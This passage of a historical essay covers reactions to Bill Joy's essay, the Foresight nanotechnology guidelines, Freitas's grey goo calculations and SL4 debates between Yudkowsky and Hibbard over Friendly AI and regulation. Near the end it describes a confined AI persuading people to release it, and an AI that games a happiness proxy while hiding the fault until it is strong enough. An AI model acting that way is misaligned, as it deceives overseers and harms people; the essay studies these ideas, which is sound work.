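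Some replies were calmer. Toth-Fejel (2000), in *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, wrote on 20 May that he had known of such dangers long before Joy, and that people would most likely "muddle through with only a few major catastrophes". In Chaudhry's report, Koza recalled that scientists had already discussed the issues around AI and genetic engineering in the early 1990s. Joy had heard the objection that experts already knew about these issues before he published. He replied that "knowing is not a rationale for not acting" and asked whether the experts' discussions had reached anyone else.

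### How far it went towards mobilisation

The essay achieved attention, the first of the four stages, and drew more of it than any earlier discussion of these dangers. In July, Karin (2000), who directed a supercomputing partnership, wrote that it was still getting a lot of "buzz" and that CNN had recently interviewed Joy. Interest among forum users was less steady. On 27 May, Steven (2000) reported in *Stanford Spiritual Robots Webcast* that few people had commented on the online video of the Stanford panel and that its second part would not appear until the end of June. He suggested that Extropians post messages demanding the rest.

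Many people in the forums agreed that the danger was real, but very few of those whose comments survive agreed with Joy about what to do. Joy told Chaudhry that the computer industry had not shown much concern and that "Ordinary people seem more able to get the point", but he offered no evidence beyond his own impression. He had sent the essay to a few hundred senior staff at Sun. Most did not answer, but the 25 replies he received were all supportive, which he found encouraging because people at Sun tended to question everything. *Tech Patriarch Sees Need to Keep Robotic, Genetic Genies in Bottle*, a newspaper article copied to the Extropians in April, compared most industry leaders to relatives politely humouring an ageing patriarch.

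Joy's opponents were better organised than his supporters. The Extropy Institute already had members, a website and a list of media contacts, and could produce a coordinated reply within about two months. A commenter on the second Slashdot story advertised a Foresight Institute meeting in May, at which Drexler, Joy and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky would discuss the subject, and apologised to anyone who could not afford to attend. Joy took the issues to existing elite institutions. He had raised them twice at Aspen Institute events and had proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take them up alongside its work on arms control. There is no sign that readers formed a group to campaign for relinquishment.

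Joy's essay also made no public demand. It asked scientists to examine their consciences but gave other readers no task, and it named no official or company that could grant what Joy wanted. After skimming the essay, Everstar asked on Slashdot, "What am I supposed to do about it? Unplug my computer?" By contrast, Larry Seiler had told people in 1990 to have Lotus remove their names, and Y2K activists had told them to store food or question local officials. When Garreau asked Joy how he personally would stop the process, Joy began to talk about Sun's efforts to be an ethical innovator and then said, "I'm trailing off here." A month later he told Salon that people were "a very long way from any prospect of any action". He had sent the essay to Andy Grove and Gordon Moore of Intel, which made the ever faster chips that worried him, and said this was all he could do.

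## How nanotechnologists answered the grey goo fear, 1999–2002

When Joy's essay brought grey goo into the newspapers, the Foresight Institute already had draft safety rules for self-copying machines. Within two months, a researcher close to the institute had calculated how fast such machines could consume the living world. The rules did not call for giving up molecular nanotechnology, and the researcher proposed a moratorium on only one part of it.

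### The Foresight Guidelines

The rules began at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. The participants included Drexler, Peterson, Merkle, Glenn Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, and James Bennett, who had argued against export controls in 1994. Robert Freitas of the nanotechnology company Zyvex critiqued the draft, and Merkle and Neil Jacobstein revised it. According to the Foresight Institute, Joy took part in a session on the draft in May 2000 and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. The institute released the first public version on 14 June with a press release, *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000).

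The strictest rule was that "Artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment." The guidelines listed several ways to achieve this. Designers could make a machine depend on an artificial "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, so that it could not copy itself if it escaped. They could also make it rely on instructions broadcast from outside, so that it would stop copying when somebody switched off the transmitter. If a machine carried its own blueprint, they should encrypt the blueprint so that any copying error would scramble all of it. A mutant would then fail, and the machines could not evolve a way round their other limits.

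Foresight could not enforce any of this. It suggested that insurers give discounts to companies that certified their compliance, and that only people who had agreed to the rules should get the most powerful tools. Later versions might add laboratory certificates, surprise inspections and stiff penalties. The model was the American guidelines on recombinant DNA, which privately funded researchers had followed voluntarily. Zyvex became the first company to support the new rules, and its chief executive, James Von Ehr, wanted funding agencies, including military ones, to require a pledge to follow them. But Zyvex employed Merkle and Freitas, so its support was weak evidence that other companies would sign.

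Will Ware, the sci.nanotech regular, told Slashdot readers in 2001 that the guidelines would do much to prevent accidents but relied on developers to police themselves and would not stop terrorists. But in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle quote the physicist Freeman Dyson's view that the rules might be "a bit too cautious", though people could relax them later.

Ware's objection is the more serious one, and Foresight's own case against a ban supports it. The guidelines warn that a ban that was 99.99% effective would leave the technology to the 0.01% who evaded it. Some developers would also ignore voluntary rules, and probably more of them than would evade a ban. Foresight could answer that its rules, unlike a ban, left everyone else free to build defences, but then safety would depend on the defences rather than the rules. Version 4 of the guidelines, in 2004, moved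 no closer to enforcement. Foresight presented it as a set of scorecards developers could use to assess themselves.

### Freitas's calculation

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) used "ecophagy" to mean replicators consuming the living world. He thought living things were the most likely target because they supply both carbon and fuel. He put their total mass at about five trillion tonnes. Just under a quarter of that is carbon, enough for a little over a trillion tonnes of diamond-like machines.

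He estimated that the simplest machine able to do this would have about 70 million atoms and take at least 100 seconds to copy itself, a tenth of the time in Drexler's 1986 example. Starting from one such machine, the total mass would have to grow by a factor of about 7 × 10³². This would take 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours, at the fastest possible rate of growth.

That figure does not include travel time. Machines that drift on the wind at 10 metres a second would need about a month to cover the Earth from a single laboratory. An attacker who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut this to 40 minutes, so distance gives some protection against an accident but very little against an attack.

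Heat is a more general limit. To turn a leaf into a machine, a replicator has to break the leaf's molecules apart and form new bonds, and any energy it doesn't recover from each step becomes heat. Freitas used Drexler's estimate of 100 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram of product, about five times the energy in a kilogram of wood.

The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it gets warmer, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. In Freitas's model, a surface that is 4°C warmer sheds about 10¹⁶ watts more than it receives from the sun, roughly a thousand times the power humanity was generating. The replicators could not release heat any faster than this without warming the planet further. Freitas multiplied the mass of all living things by 100 MJ per kilogram to get 5 × 10²³ joules. Dividing this by 10¹⁶ watts gives 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about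 20 months.

Freitas chose a 4°C rise because he thought climatologists would notice it immediately. Replicators could work faster only by producing more heat, which would make them easier to detect. His model starts at about 8°C because it leaves out the greenhouse effect. The table converts some of his results into everyday units.

| Average surface temperature | Last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | At 10 MJ/kg | At 0.1 MJ/kg |
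|---|---|---|---|
| 12°C | 19 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 100°C, when water boils | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

These times cover only the last doubling. In the 27°C case, the machines could copy themselves freely until they weighed about 50 million tonnes, a thousandth of one per cent of all living matter. After that, each doubling would take twice as long as the one before, because twice as many machines would have to share the same heat allowance. The remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months in all. By the same method, the 20-month takeover would really last about three years.

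### The assumptions behind the 20 months

On 13 May 2000 the cryptographer Hal Finney posted a critique, *Freitas on Gray Goo*, to the Extropians list (Finney 2000). He thanked Freitas for bringing numbers to a debate that had mostly dealt in generalities, but called the 20-month scenario absurd. It assumed that the goo was trying to stay hidden, and he thought people would notice the loss of New York regardless of temperature readings. Robert Bradbury, who had reviewed the paper and prepared its web version, agreed and said that the paper's purpose was to set limits.

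Finney's more important objection was to the figure of 100 MJ. Plants use only 38 MJ by Freitas's own estimate, and Drexler thought 0.1 MJ was possible in theory. At 10 MJ, the seven months would shrink to about three weeks. Bradbury replied that early machines would be less efficient than living things, which have had billions of years to improve. He also knew of no evidence that a machine could be both efficient and fast, since processes that waste little energy have to run slowly. This is a reasonable defence of the figure for early nanotechnology, but it does not justify the paper's broader claim that every scenario Freitas examined appeared to allow early detection.

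The total amount of heat is also doubtful, for a reason neither man mentioned. Freitas calculates elsewhere in the paper that burning all living matter would release about 10²³ joules, a fifth of the heat he assumed in his 20-month estimate. Replicators that live on plants and animals cannot release more energy than their food contains, and those that run on sunlight add little heat, because the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. If the takeover released only 10²³ joules, it could warm the Earth by 4°C and still finish in about four months. A faster takeover would still warm the Earth more, but there would no longer be a comfortable margin of time.

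### Dust, plankton and deliberate attack

Freitas also considered replicators that would grow elsewhere before they threatened life on land. "Gray plankton" would feed on methane under the seabed, and he thought sensors could detect its heat before it used a billionth of the ocean's non-living carbon. "Gray lichens" would build themselves from rock and sunlight, and would need at least 2.6 years to match the mass of all living things. He thought the highest near-term risk might be a much simpler machine that consumed a single uniform material, such as the asphalt or tyre rubber found along roads worldwide.

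"Gray dust" would give much less warning. These machines would float in the air, run on sunlight and take nearly all their material from the atmosphere. Freitas calculated that they could block 1% of the sunlight, enough for existing instruments to notice, after 1.85 days, and would reach what he counted as complete opacity three and a half hours later. Better dust monitors might detect them at a hundred-millionth of their final mass, which at his growth rate would give about 14 hours' warning.

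He proposed a defensive fleet of robots that could not copy themselves. A million sites would each launch 88 kg of them, and together the robots would drag an extremely fine net through the whole atmosphere in about 24 hours. He pointed out that the dust would stop multiplying exponentially once it had shaded itself, so the robots could catch up. Somebody would have to build them and put them in place beforehand.

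An attacker might let replicators multiply quietly, then have them stop copying themselves and start destroying. Freitas thought defenders would have three advantages while the replicators were still multiplying. They could prepare in advance, their machines would not have to copy themselves while fighting, and breaking a complicated machine is easier than building one. Once the replicators stopped copying themselves, only preparation would remain fully effective. He therefore imagined 10²¹ microscopic robots that would inspect every cell on Earth, apart from bacteria, about once a year. They would fill only about 1,000 cubic metres and use 10 gigawatts.

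Finney thought this defence would be among the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable, and that goo could destroy the world ten times over before anyone finished building it. He noticed that Freitas had matched these robots against replicators less efficient than a green plant. Bradbury answered that monitoring could begin with existing heat sensors and improve along with the threat. This addressed detection but not Offutt's older objection about testing a shield. Bradbury agreed, though, that the paper had not settled the matter.

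Freitas recommended infrared satellites to watch for unexplained hot spots, a long-term research programme on defences, and an immediate international moratorium on building autonomous machines that forage and copy themselves. The moratorium would allow simulations and biological research to continue. It was a narrow form of relinquishment, with a much clearer boundary than Joy had drawn. Joy still rejected any defensive shield. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he called the idea "outlandishly dangerous" in late 2000.

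Finney also suspected that Foresight had made a political decision to play down grey goo. Bradbury doubted it, and said Freitas had pressed the institute not to comment on Joy's essay until it had some numbers. The institute did announce the paper on its website, under the heading "Thinking about nanotech accidents", and asked people to read or skim it before that month's members' meeting.

### Nanodot and the "window of vulnerability"

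The announcement appeared on Nanodot, Foresight's news and discussion site. Nanodot used Slashdot's software and conventions, including a joke department name above each story. In the Foresight Institute's *Big discussion of Foresight Guidelines on nanotech safety*, an editor called Slashdot "our parent website" and sent readers there to read the discussion of the guidelines. The Foresight Institute explained that readers could also get headlines by email every night or every week.

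Much of the discussion in posts kept by the Foresight Institute was practical. One reader proposed a nanotechnology mutual fund. Another needed help with a 74-year-old scientist who was telling managers on a Navy project that the random jostling of molecules made the idea of nanomachines ridiculous. Sharad Bailur wrote from India that he had just discovered the subject and feared that "absolute human evil" would be a much harder problem than the optimists thought.

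Others worried about how the public would react. Bryan Bruns, in a post archived by the Foresight Institute, drew a lesson from activists who had destroyed test plots of genetically modified plants. He thought the best publicity would stress medical benefits and take safety seriously, but he also wanted better public decisions. He suggested citizens' juries because he thought people needed to recommend policies as well as agree on facts. His proposal went further than Drexler's fact forums, which left policy to others.

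Nanodot's editors were less patient with critics. When the Stanford biophysicist Steven Block told nanotechnology's enthusiasts to wake up, Nanodot published a post about him, which an editor later toned down at the request of a former conference chair. The revised version, which the Foresight Institute still displays, conceded that Block made some good points, then asked whether being called both Pollyanna and Chicken Little meant that "we are about right". Being called both did not show that Foresight was right, because it could be too optimistic about when assemblers would arrive and also too worried about what they would do.

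The site's most developed argument against Joy came from Reynolds, a Foresight board member. Foresight Institute's *Dangers of Nanotech "Relinquishment"* quotes his suggestion that the problem might be too little technology, not too much. He thought dangerous uses might have the advantage early in nanotechnology's development, but that people could probably contain them once the technology matured. The world would be most at risk in between, and limits on research might lengthen this "window of vulnerability" by slowing the protective technologies.

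The argument works only if limits slow the defenders more than the attackers. If they delay both equally, the dangerous period starts later but lasts no longer. Reynolds and Dave Kopel offered evidence for this difference in *Wait a Nano-Second*, published by *National Review Online* in July 2000. They pointed to Biopreparat, the organisation behind the Soviet Union's treaty-breaking work on anthrax and smallpox. They thought secret nanotechnology research was likely too, because people could do it on small budgets in places that were hard to find. Atkins (2000) forwarded the article to the Extropians within days, in *Dangers of Bill Joy's nanotech-thinking, from National Review*.

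Biopreparat is good evidence that a treaty without inspections can restrain only the honest side. But the claim about small budgets fits badly with Freitas's paper, which says that a replicator able to eat the biosphere would take a long, deliberate effort and very careful design. If Freitas was right, small secret laboratories would struggle to build one, and inspectors would have larger projects to look for. Reynolds's case is stronger for simpler weapons. He also assumes that defence eventually wins, which Offutt and Joy disputed.

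### Slashdot, November 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, journalists asked what terrorists might do with nanotechnology. Foresight thought the attacks strengthened its case for moving quickly. The Kurzweil Library's *Nanotechnology*, an article on the lessons of the attacks, argued that the longer people waited, the smaller and easier to hide a weapons project would become. In Small Times' *Nanotech's dark side debated* (2001), Reynolds said that the best defence against misuse was "good nanotechnology". Slashdot linked to the Small Times article on 2 November, and Slashdot readers wrote 236 comments.

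Ware summarized Freitas's result in one sentence, writing that grey goo would either work very slowly or give off so much heat that satellites could detect it. The summary was accurate, but it left out the assumption of 100 MJ, the few hours' warning of grey dust and the proposed moratorium. It also did not distinguish between detecting goo and stopping it. Readers who did not follow his link would have thought the result was settled, when it depended on Freitas's assumptions.

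Even this short version seems to have had little effect. None of the surviving comments that Slashdot readers marked as insightful mention waste heat. Spy Hunter, whose comment had the top score of 5, thought self-copying machines practically impossible because they would need memory, sensors, power and scarce elements, and noted that algae had not turned the world into "green goo". On scarce elements, Freitas had already calculated that a shortage of sulphur might make copying up to 41 times slower, which would delay it but not prevent it. Christopher Thomas gave the simplest reply, that bacteria already copy themselves, so such machines are possible.

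Kasreyn feared that rogue machines would overwhelm an area before anyone "could even draw five measured breaths". Freitas estimated that even the fastest plausible replicator would take 100 seconds to make its first copy. But Kasreyn also asked who would watch the security machines if one of them went wrong. Joy had raised the same problem, and Freitas's estimates did not solve it.

Not everyone knew about the guidelines either. cerberus1949, who was worried about a suicidal cult with nanoweapons, wrote that he saw no "guidelines or safeguards in the near future". Ware posted a link to the guidelines 21 minutes later. The article they were discussing had also mentioned them, according to Foresight Institute's *Article discusses potential dangers, misuse of nanotech*.

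Many readers were more interested in deliberate attacks than in runaway machines. TACD, whose comment also scored 5, pointed out that the hijackers had used box-cutters and airliners, and thought a Western power was more likely than Osama bin Laden to use nanotechnology in war. Another reader asked why a terrorist would bother with nanobots when nerve gas worked. These comments had more to do with Freitas's section on deliberate attack than with his 20-month figure, but Ware's summary had not mentioned that section.

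On 5 November, after most of the discussion was over, Chris Phoenix gave the best answer to the fear of an accident. Phoenix, who had commented on drafts of Freitas's paper, wrote that a desktop factory would be much easier to program than a mass of free-floating assemblers, and that Drexler had proposed such a factory in 1992. Machines fixed inside a factory cannot get out and consume a forest, so this design needs neither satellites nor an immune system to prevent accidental goo. Drexler and Phoenix developed the argument in a 2004 paper. Phoenix also said that grey goo was not a "key part" of Foresight's story, or even very important, which is hard to reconcile with the strictest rule in the guidelines.

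A year later Slashdot readers discussed a longer paper by Reynolds. The discussion, *Don't Stymie Nanotech*, drew 352 comments. One reader objected that the grey goo idea ignored how the machines would get energy and lose heat. Another, who took Reynolds to oppose even modest regulation, thought a ban on all nanotechnology was impossible and a ban on self-copying machines was feasible but unwise. He concluded that governments should probably regulate those machines and leave ordinary materials research alone.

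## AI risk on the SL4 mailing list, 2000–2003

Foresight could write rules for replicators because its members had a fairly definite machine in mind. People who worried about superhuman AI had no agreed design to write rules for, and many doubted that a government could help. They did much of their arguing on Yudkowsky's mailing list SL4. In May 2003 one participant called for a public movement to regulate AI, and the replies show why the community did not start one despite its worries.

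### Shock levels

SL4 stands for "Shock Level Four". Yudkowsky had devised a scale of future technologies, with superintelligence and the Singularity at level 4. A person's level was meant to reflect the most extreme ideas they could consider calmly. Yudkowsky explained that someone at level 2 should be able to think about exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair". Most people used the levels to describe what fascinated them instead, and he was inclined to accept this.

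Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* called the scale a tool of "memetic engineering", the deliberate spreading of ideas, and noted that careful wording could move people up it. Yudkowsky used the scale to gather people who needed no such persuasion on his new list. But being calm about an idea is not evidence that it is true, and a community that ranks people by how calmly they take ideas can easily mistake an outsider's objection for fright. In a later online discussion, *Shock levels are point estimates*, a former Singularitarian said he could comfortably talk about the wildest scenario without believing it would happen. He added that the people who consider the higher levels more correct are those already at them.

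The first message to SL4 went out on 6 February 2000, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and the list at first used the same hosting service as Yudkowsky's Singularitarian list. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, Gordon Worley, an early member, writes that Yudkowsky had argued on the Extropians list that most people cannot think coherently about technology too many shock levels above what they already know, so he started a separate list for those who could.

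Worley had come to the Extropians in the late 1990s and then followed Yudkowsky to SL4. More than twenty years later, his best guess was that something on Slashdot had led him to the Extropians, and he was "pretty sure nanobots or cryonics were involved". Others heard of SL4 from its members. In April 2001 someone called Paul told the Extropians that SL4's archive had recent discussions of how the public would react to the Singularity and how Yudkowsky's new institute should handle the media. So newcomers tended to come from communities that already took these ideas seriously.

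In November 2000 Max More introduced an approval procedure to keep troublemakers off the Extropians list. Yudkowsky predicted that it would kill the list, whose main value was as a meeting place for futurists. He thought the list needed moderators who were more willing to use their power, and he ran SL4 on that principle. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) invited the Extropians to SL4's first online chat and warned them that SL4 was a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, and that it preferred advanced topics to going over the basics again. The Extropy Institute lent its server for the chat.

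The chat room that grew out of the list was looser. A dozen or more people were usually there, and SL4's page about the room called it "sometimes newbie-friendly" and acknowledged a considerable overlap with the Extropians' room. The list's rule against repeating the basics saved regular members a lot of time, but it also covered the question of whether anyone was likely to build a superhuman AI, which newcomers were the most likely to ask.

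### From haste to "default dangerous"

When SL4 began, Yudkowsky still wanted the Singularity to come as soon as possible. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out the technologies and actions needed to reach it and proposed an institution to carry them out. The plan, which he sent to the Singularitarian, Extropians and transhuman lists on 1 January 2000, included starting an AI industry. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 1999) described the last few years before the Singularity, with an AI on every personal computer and programmers openly discussing how to set it off. He wrote that it would be "a madhouse" if it happened in public.

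Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000 with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur he had met on the Extropians list, and Sabine Stoeckel, later Sabine Atkins. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's tax forms listed its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By September, Yudkowsky had declared large parts of his plan obsolete. He added a note to it saying that an AI industry might be unnecessary and that the institute did not intend to develop its AI as open source. On the Extropians list, Adrian Tymes objected that, in practice, such a complex system would never get built unless its full design was published.

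The institute became tax-exempt and began taking donations in April 2001. That July it began work on a programming language called Flare, but cancelled it in 2003. It appointed a volunteer coordinator in 2002, and in April 2003 Yudkowsky told SL4 that it still needed an executive director and bright programmers. The community had therefore organised, as the Singularitarians had before it. The project still aimed to build the machine, but Yudkowsky had changed his mind about how dangerous it would be.

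Yudkowsky's view changed gradually. The timeline dates his realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality to some point between 2000 and 2003. Bostrom had told him so in December 1998 without persuading him. Worley remembers that whether AI was safe or dangerous by default was an important topic on SL4. He recalls that Yudkowsky made many arguments for "default dangerous", and he was eventually convinced himself.

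In one of these arguments, posted on 10 May 2003, Yudkowsky wrote that with enormous computing power, people might produce an intelligent machine by brute force, without understanding how it worked, but that nobody could produce Friendliness that way. If he was right, faster computers would make a superhuman AI easier to build without making a safe one any easier, and someone could destroy the world without meaning any harm. List members also did not assume that people could keep such a machine confined. In 2002, some of them role-played conversations in which one person, as a confined AI, tried to persuade another to release it.

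The brute-force argument explains how an accident could happen, but it does not establish that one is nearly certain. For that, Yudkowsky also needed to show that goals chosen without understanding would almost never suit people, and that nobody could correct the machine afterwards. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), Goertzel accepted that advanced AI might threaten human existence, but rejected the institute's much stronger claim that an AI built without a proof of safety would very probably end the human race. He said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had not found a clear logical argument for the claim.

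Members who were convinced of the risk could do little about it. Worley recalls that many of them thought AI would be dangerous and that "we were all too stupid to help". In one exchange, Worley got some basic reasoning about probability wrong, which frustrated Yudkowsky so much that he wrote a guide to Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Yudkowsky was also planning a book on rationality to attract talented people. SL4's members first had to learn to think better, and then perhaps a handful of them could work on the problem.

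### "Creating Friendly AI"

The institute released a draft of Yudkowsky's "Creating Friendly AI" on 18 April 2001 and the first full version on 15 June, a day after releasing a shorter set of guidelines for other AI researchers. In the paper, Yudkowsky tried to design a machine that could find and correct mistakes in its own values, the kind of mistakes that had worried him in his dispute with Bostrom.

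The AI would have one "supergoal", which all its other goals would serve. It would keep revising the programmers' first description of the supergoal as it learned what the supergoal ought to contain. To decide which parts to trust, the AI would model the process that had created it and judge whether each factor in that process was a good reason for having a goal. Yudkowsky called this "causal validity semantics". If a goal turned out to come from a typing error, for example, the AI should stop trusting it.

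The AI would learn the content of the goal from people. It would come to know most humans well enough to divide their minds into three layers, which Yudkowsky called "panhuman", "gaussian" and "personality". These are roughly what all humans share, what varies between people along a bell curve, and what is peculiar to one person. The AI would then work towards a "normative altruism" based on the first two layers, so that no single programmer's tastes would decide the result. This was a big change from 1998, since the AI's morality would now depend on what humans are like.

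Yudkowsky also wanted the AI itself to be capable of moral improvement, rather than leaving that improvement to a human vote like the one Bostrom had suggested. In 2003 he said that the start of the twentieth century already looked barbaric, and that people of his own day would almost certainly look barbaric to later generations. He thought a machine that locked in their morality could do damage for a billion years.

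"Creating Friendly AI" also briefly discussed government. Yudkowsky expected any rules from Congress to be "completely unworkable". He also thought them unnecessary, because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to be able to make an AI Friendly.

### Hibbard's call for a public movement

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Bill Hibbard (2003) called this neglect of politics a fundamental error. He worked at the Space Science and Engineering Center in Madison, Wisconsin, and had written a book with his own proposals for safe AI. He posted the critique to SL4 and another AI list on 9 May 2003.

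He argued that superhuman AI would completely change who held power in society. The rich and powerful would realise this and try to shape the AI to protect their position. Individual researchers would probably make the breakthroughs, and many would want to benefit everyone, but wealthy organisations would hire them, buy their work or simply read it. The most powerful AIs would run on the organisations' $5 billion computers, not the researchers' $5,000 ones. Corporations would design their AIs to pursue profit, and governments would design theirs to pursue political and military power.

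Hibbard thought that only "a strong public movement driving government regulation" could make these organisations build AI that protected everyone. He wanted an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules, much as governments already did for cars, household chemicals and pollution. He thought this was more urgent because the guidelines did not strictly define words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken", so a company could define them however it liked and still claim to have complied.

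Hibbard expected researchers to resist regulation as interference with their work, and gave SL4 as an example. He wrote that this resistance had been evident when the list discussed testimony before "Congressman Brad Sherman's committee". He probably meant the House Science Committee's nanotechnology hearing of 9 April 2003, at which Kurzweil testified (recorded in *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, 2003). Sherman sat on that committee, but Sherwood Boehlert chaired it. Hibbard disagreed with the people he was describing, so his account of their reaction should be treated with some caution, but Yudkowsky quoted the passage in his reply without disputing it.

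### Accident or conflict of interest

Yudkowsky replied within a day that few people want to destroy the world on purpose: "The problem is people doing it by ..." He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI chosen values would also know how to give it values that fairly represented humanity. Without that knowledge, even someone with selfish aims would fail, because the AI would not do what they thought they had told it to. People who fought over an AI's values were therefore "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

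Yudkowsky thought Hibbard was mistakenly imagining AI as tools that would improve at about the same rate in everyone's hands, and whose safety a government inspector could judge from the design. Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that went "FOOM", his word for improving itself so fast that nobody could react. He was willing to dismiss other powerful programs as "ordinary politics", even if they had large social effects and belonged to powerful organisations.

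He also doubted that rules could help, saying that no guidelines he wrote would make a project safe unless the researcher already understood the subject well enough to have written them. He saw no chance of forcing Friendliness on an unwilling programmer, because achieving it with a willing one was already hard. He admitted that his own theory was incomplete and that lacking the full specification was alarming.

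Yudkowsky was right that good intentions would not be enough, and Hibbard had paid too little attention to accidents. But Yudkowsky's claim that there was "nothing to fight over" relied on a hopeful assumption about people. He found it hard to believe that anyone who truly understood how to build a Friendly AI would use that knowledge for something "so small and mean". Bostrom's earlier objection to trusting intelligent machines, that very intelligent people can be wicked, applies directly to the programmers.

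His brute-force argument also supported regulation more than he acknowledged. If the greatest danger came from people with huge computers and little understanding, limits on huge computers would reduce it, and an inspector could enforce them without knowing anything about Friendliness.

In a point-by-point answer on 11 May, Hibbard denied ever calling safe AI easy or regulation simple. He compared AI to nuclear power, where government inspectors checked the safety of difficult designs and public doubts had led the United States to stop building new plants. He conceded that a political movement might fail to make AI safe, but thought unsafe AI was "a sure thing" without one. Both men therefore expected disaster by default, Hibbard because of the selfishness of institutions and Yudkowsky because of the ignorance of builders. The two explanations are compatible, since a company in a hurry to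 make money is likely to employ people who don't fully understand what they are building.

Another member, Durant Schoon, defended the institute's guidelines, arguing that they concerned minds able to derive their own values. Hibbard answered that a mind can derive values only from other values, so somebody still has to choose the first ones.

### How fast it would happen

On 23 May Goertzel gave the most useful explanation of why the two sides kept misunderstanding each other. He wrote that they were divided mainly over the speed of the "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a soft takeoff, true AI arrives gradually, and governments and expert reviewers have time to act. In a hard takeoff, one project has a radical insight and its AI improves itself too quickly for them to respond. Hibbard's ideas suited a soft takeoff, while the institute's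 mostly suited a hard one. Goertzel expected a "semi-hard takeoff", somewhere in between, which he did not find very reassuring.

Hibbard replied on 26 May that the first intelligent machines might be decades away, and that the Singularity would follow years or even decades later. He thought progress would be slow because of the grounding problem, the need to connect words with experience. A machine could not reason intelligently about horses, he wrote, until it had connected the word "horse" with how horses look, sound, smell and feel. A superintelligent machine might also need a long time to acquire good judgement, as people do.

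This left time for politics. The public had already learned from films and books to fear intelligent machines, so people would be frightened when real ones started to surprise them, and politicians would respond. Hibbard saw three choices for governments. They could prohibit AI, as Joy wanted, regulate it, or leave it alone, which Hibbard said most SL4 members preferred. He thought prohibition was impossible, because people would want the benefits and somebody would always break the ban. He put the chance that unregulated AI would be unsafe at close to 100%.

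Hibbard then answered objections. Some had said that government employees were too stupid to understand AI designs, and he cited the Manhattan Project as a counterexample. Others had said that regulation would slow down honest projects and let outlaws win. He replied that outlaws would have to hide their computers and staff, while honest projects could draw on public money. Federal spending was about $2.3 trillion a year, and he could easily imagine a safe AI project on about that scale. He had the most trouble with countries that did not regulate. He called this "a disturbing problem" and hoped that democracies, being richer and increasingly cooperative, would get there first. That hope is a weak answer to Vinge's argument about competition, because a safe project racing an unsafe one has good reason to skip its own inspections.

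Hibbard has so far been more accurate than Yudkowsky about timing. As he predicted, AI has improved in public over many years, and the largest systems belong to wealthy companies with enormous computers. His reasoning was less accurate, since programs trained mostly on text have become far more capable than they could be if the grounding argument were right. A hard takeoff could still happen, but even in 2003 that possibility was a poor reason for doing nothing about a soft one.

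### One enforceable regulation

Yudkowsky was tired of general calls for regulation. On 26 May he repeated a challenge that he said no one had met. He asked Hibbard to name "one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity if a government tried to enforce it.

Hibbard answered on 29 May that he had no practical experience of regulation or law enforcement and that professionals would have to refine his ideas. His rule covered any machine that could learn and carry out more than a set number of mathematical operations per second. Such a machine would have to start with human happiness as its only goal. Experts in human behaviour would train it to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language.

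He suggested a threshold of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which was meant to spare ordinary computing but catch anything much more intelligent than a person. He would exempt machines that did not learn, including most weather models, and let people apply for exemptions for harmless learning programs. He linked to a facility that ran at 4 × 10¹³ operations per second, a twenty-fifth of his limit, as an example of where machine intelligence would probably first appear.

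Hibbard described two ways to enforce the rule. In the strict version, only a government project could build learning machines above the threshold, and the national academies of engineering and science would review several competing designs. In the looser version, private projects could also get a licence, but they would have to convince inspectors embedded in their design teams that the design complied.

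To find illegal projects, he wanted to control chips, which are used everywhere but made in far fewer places. Every chip above a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the threshold would contain a device that detected its use in a large cluster working on a single problem. The chip would stop working without an inspection certificate. Governments could also ban open sales of such chips and allow them only in inspected computer centres. Police could recruit informers, since a large project needs many people and outlaws quarrel. Treaties would ban military use of learning machines above the threshold, and an international body like the nuclear inspectorate would coordinate inspections.

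He then listed ways the plan might fail. A new technology might let anyone with $100 million build a vastly faster computer. Goertzel's own project, Novamente, might reach human intelligence with only 10¹¹ operations per second. Or Saddam Hussein might use truckloads of $100 bills to buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire brilliant designers in a remote part of Kazakhstan.

The numbers would have needed frequent revision. The fastest supercomputer passed 10¹⁵ operations per second in 2008. If the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses is counted, a single data-centre chip can now reach the threshold, and an ordinary phone exceeds the limit he had in mind for chips on open sale. A regulator could raise the limit, but if programs also became more efficient, the higher limit would allow the machines it was meant to restrict.

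Even so, Hibbard had provided the detail the challenge asked for. An inspector can measure a computer's speed and count the chips in a building, though legislators took up computing thresholds for AI only much later. Few others were as specific. Alignment Forum's *Regulation and AI risk*, a later survey, criticizes several advocates of AI regulation for being vague on the details. The weakest part of Hibbard's rule was the goal it required.

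### Smiling mannequins

Yudkowsky attacked this goal the same day. He argued that a machine designed to seek signs of happiness could get them by drugging people, or by replacing them with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" that had happy faces. The machine would seem to work well while it was too weak to do this or calculated that it would lose the fight, so nobody would notice the fault in time to correct it.

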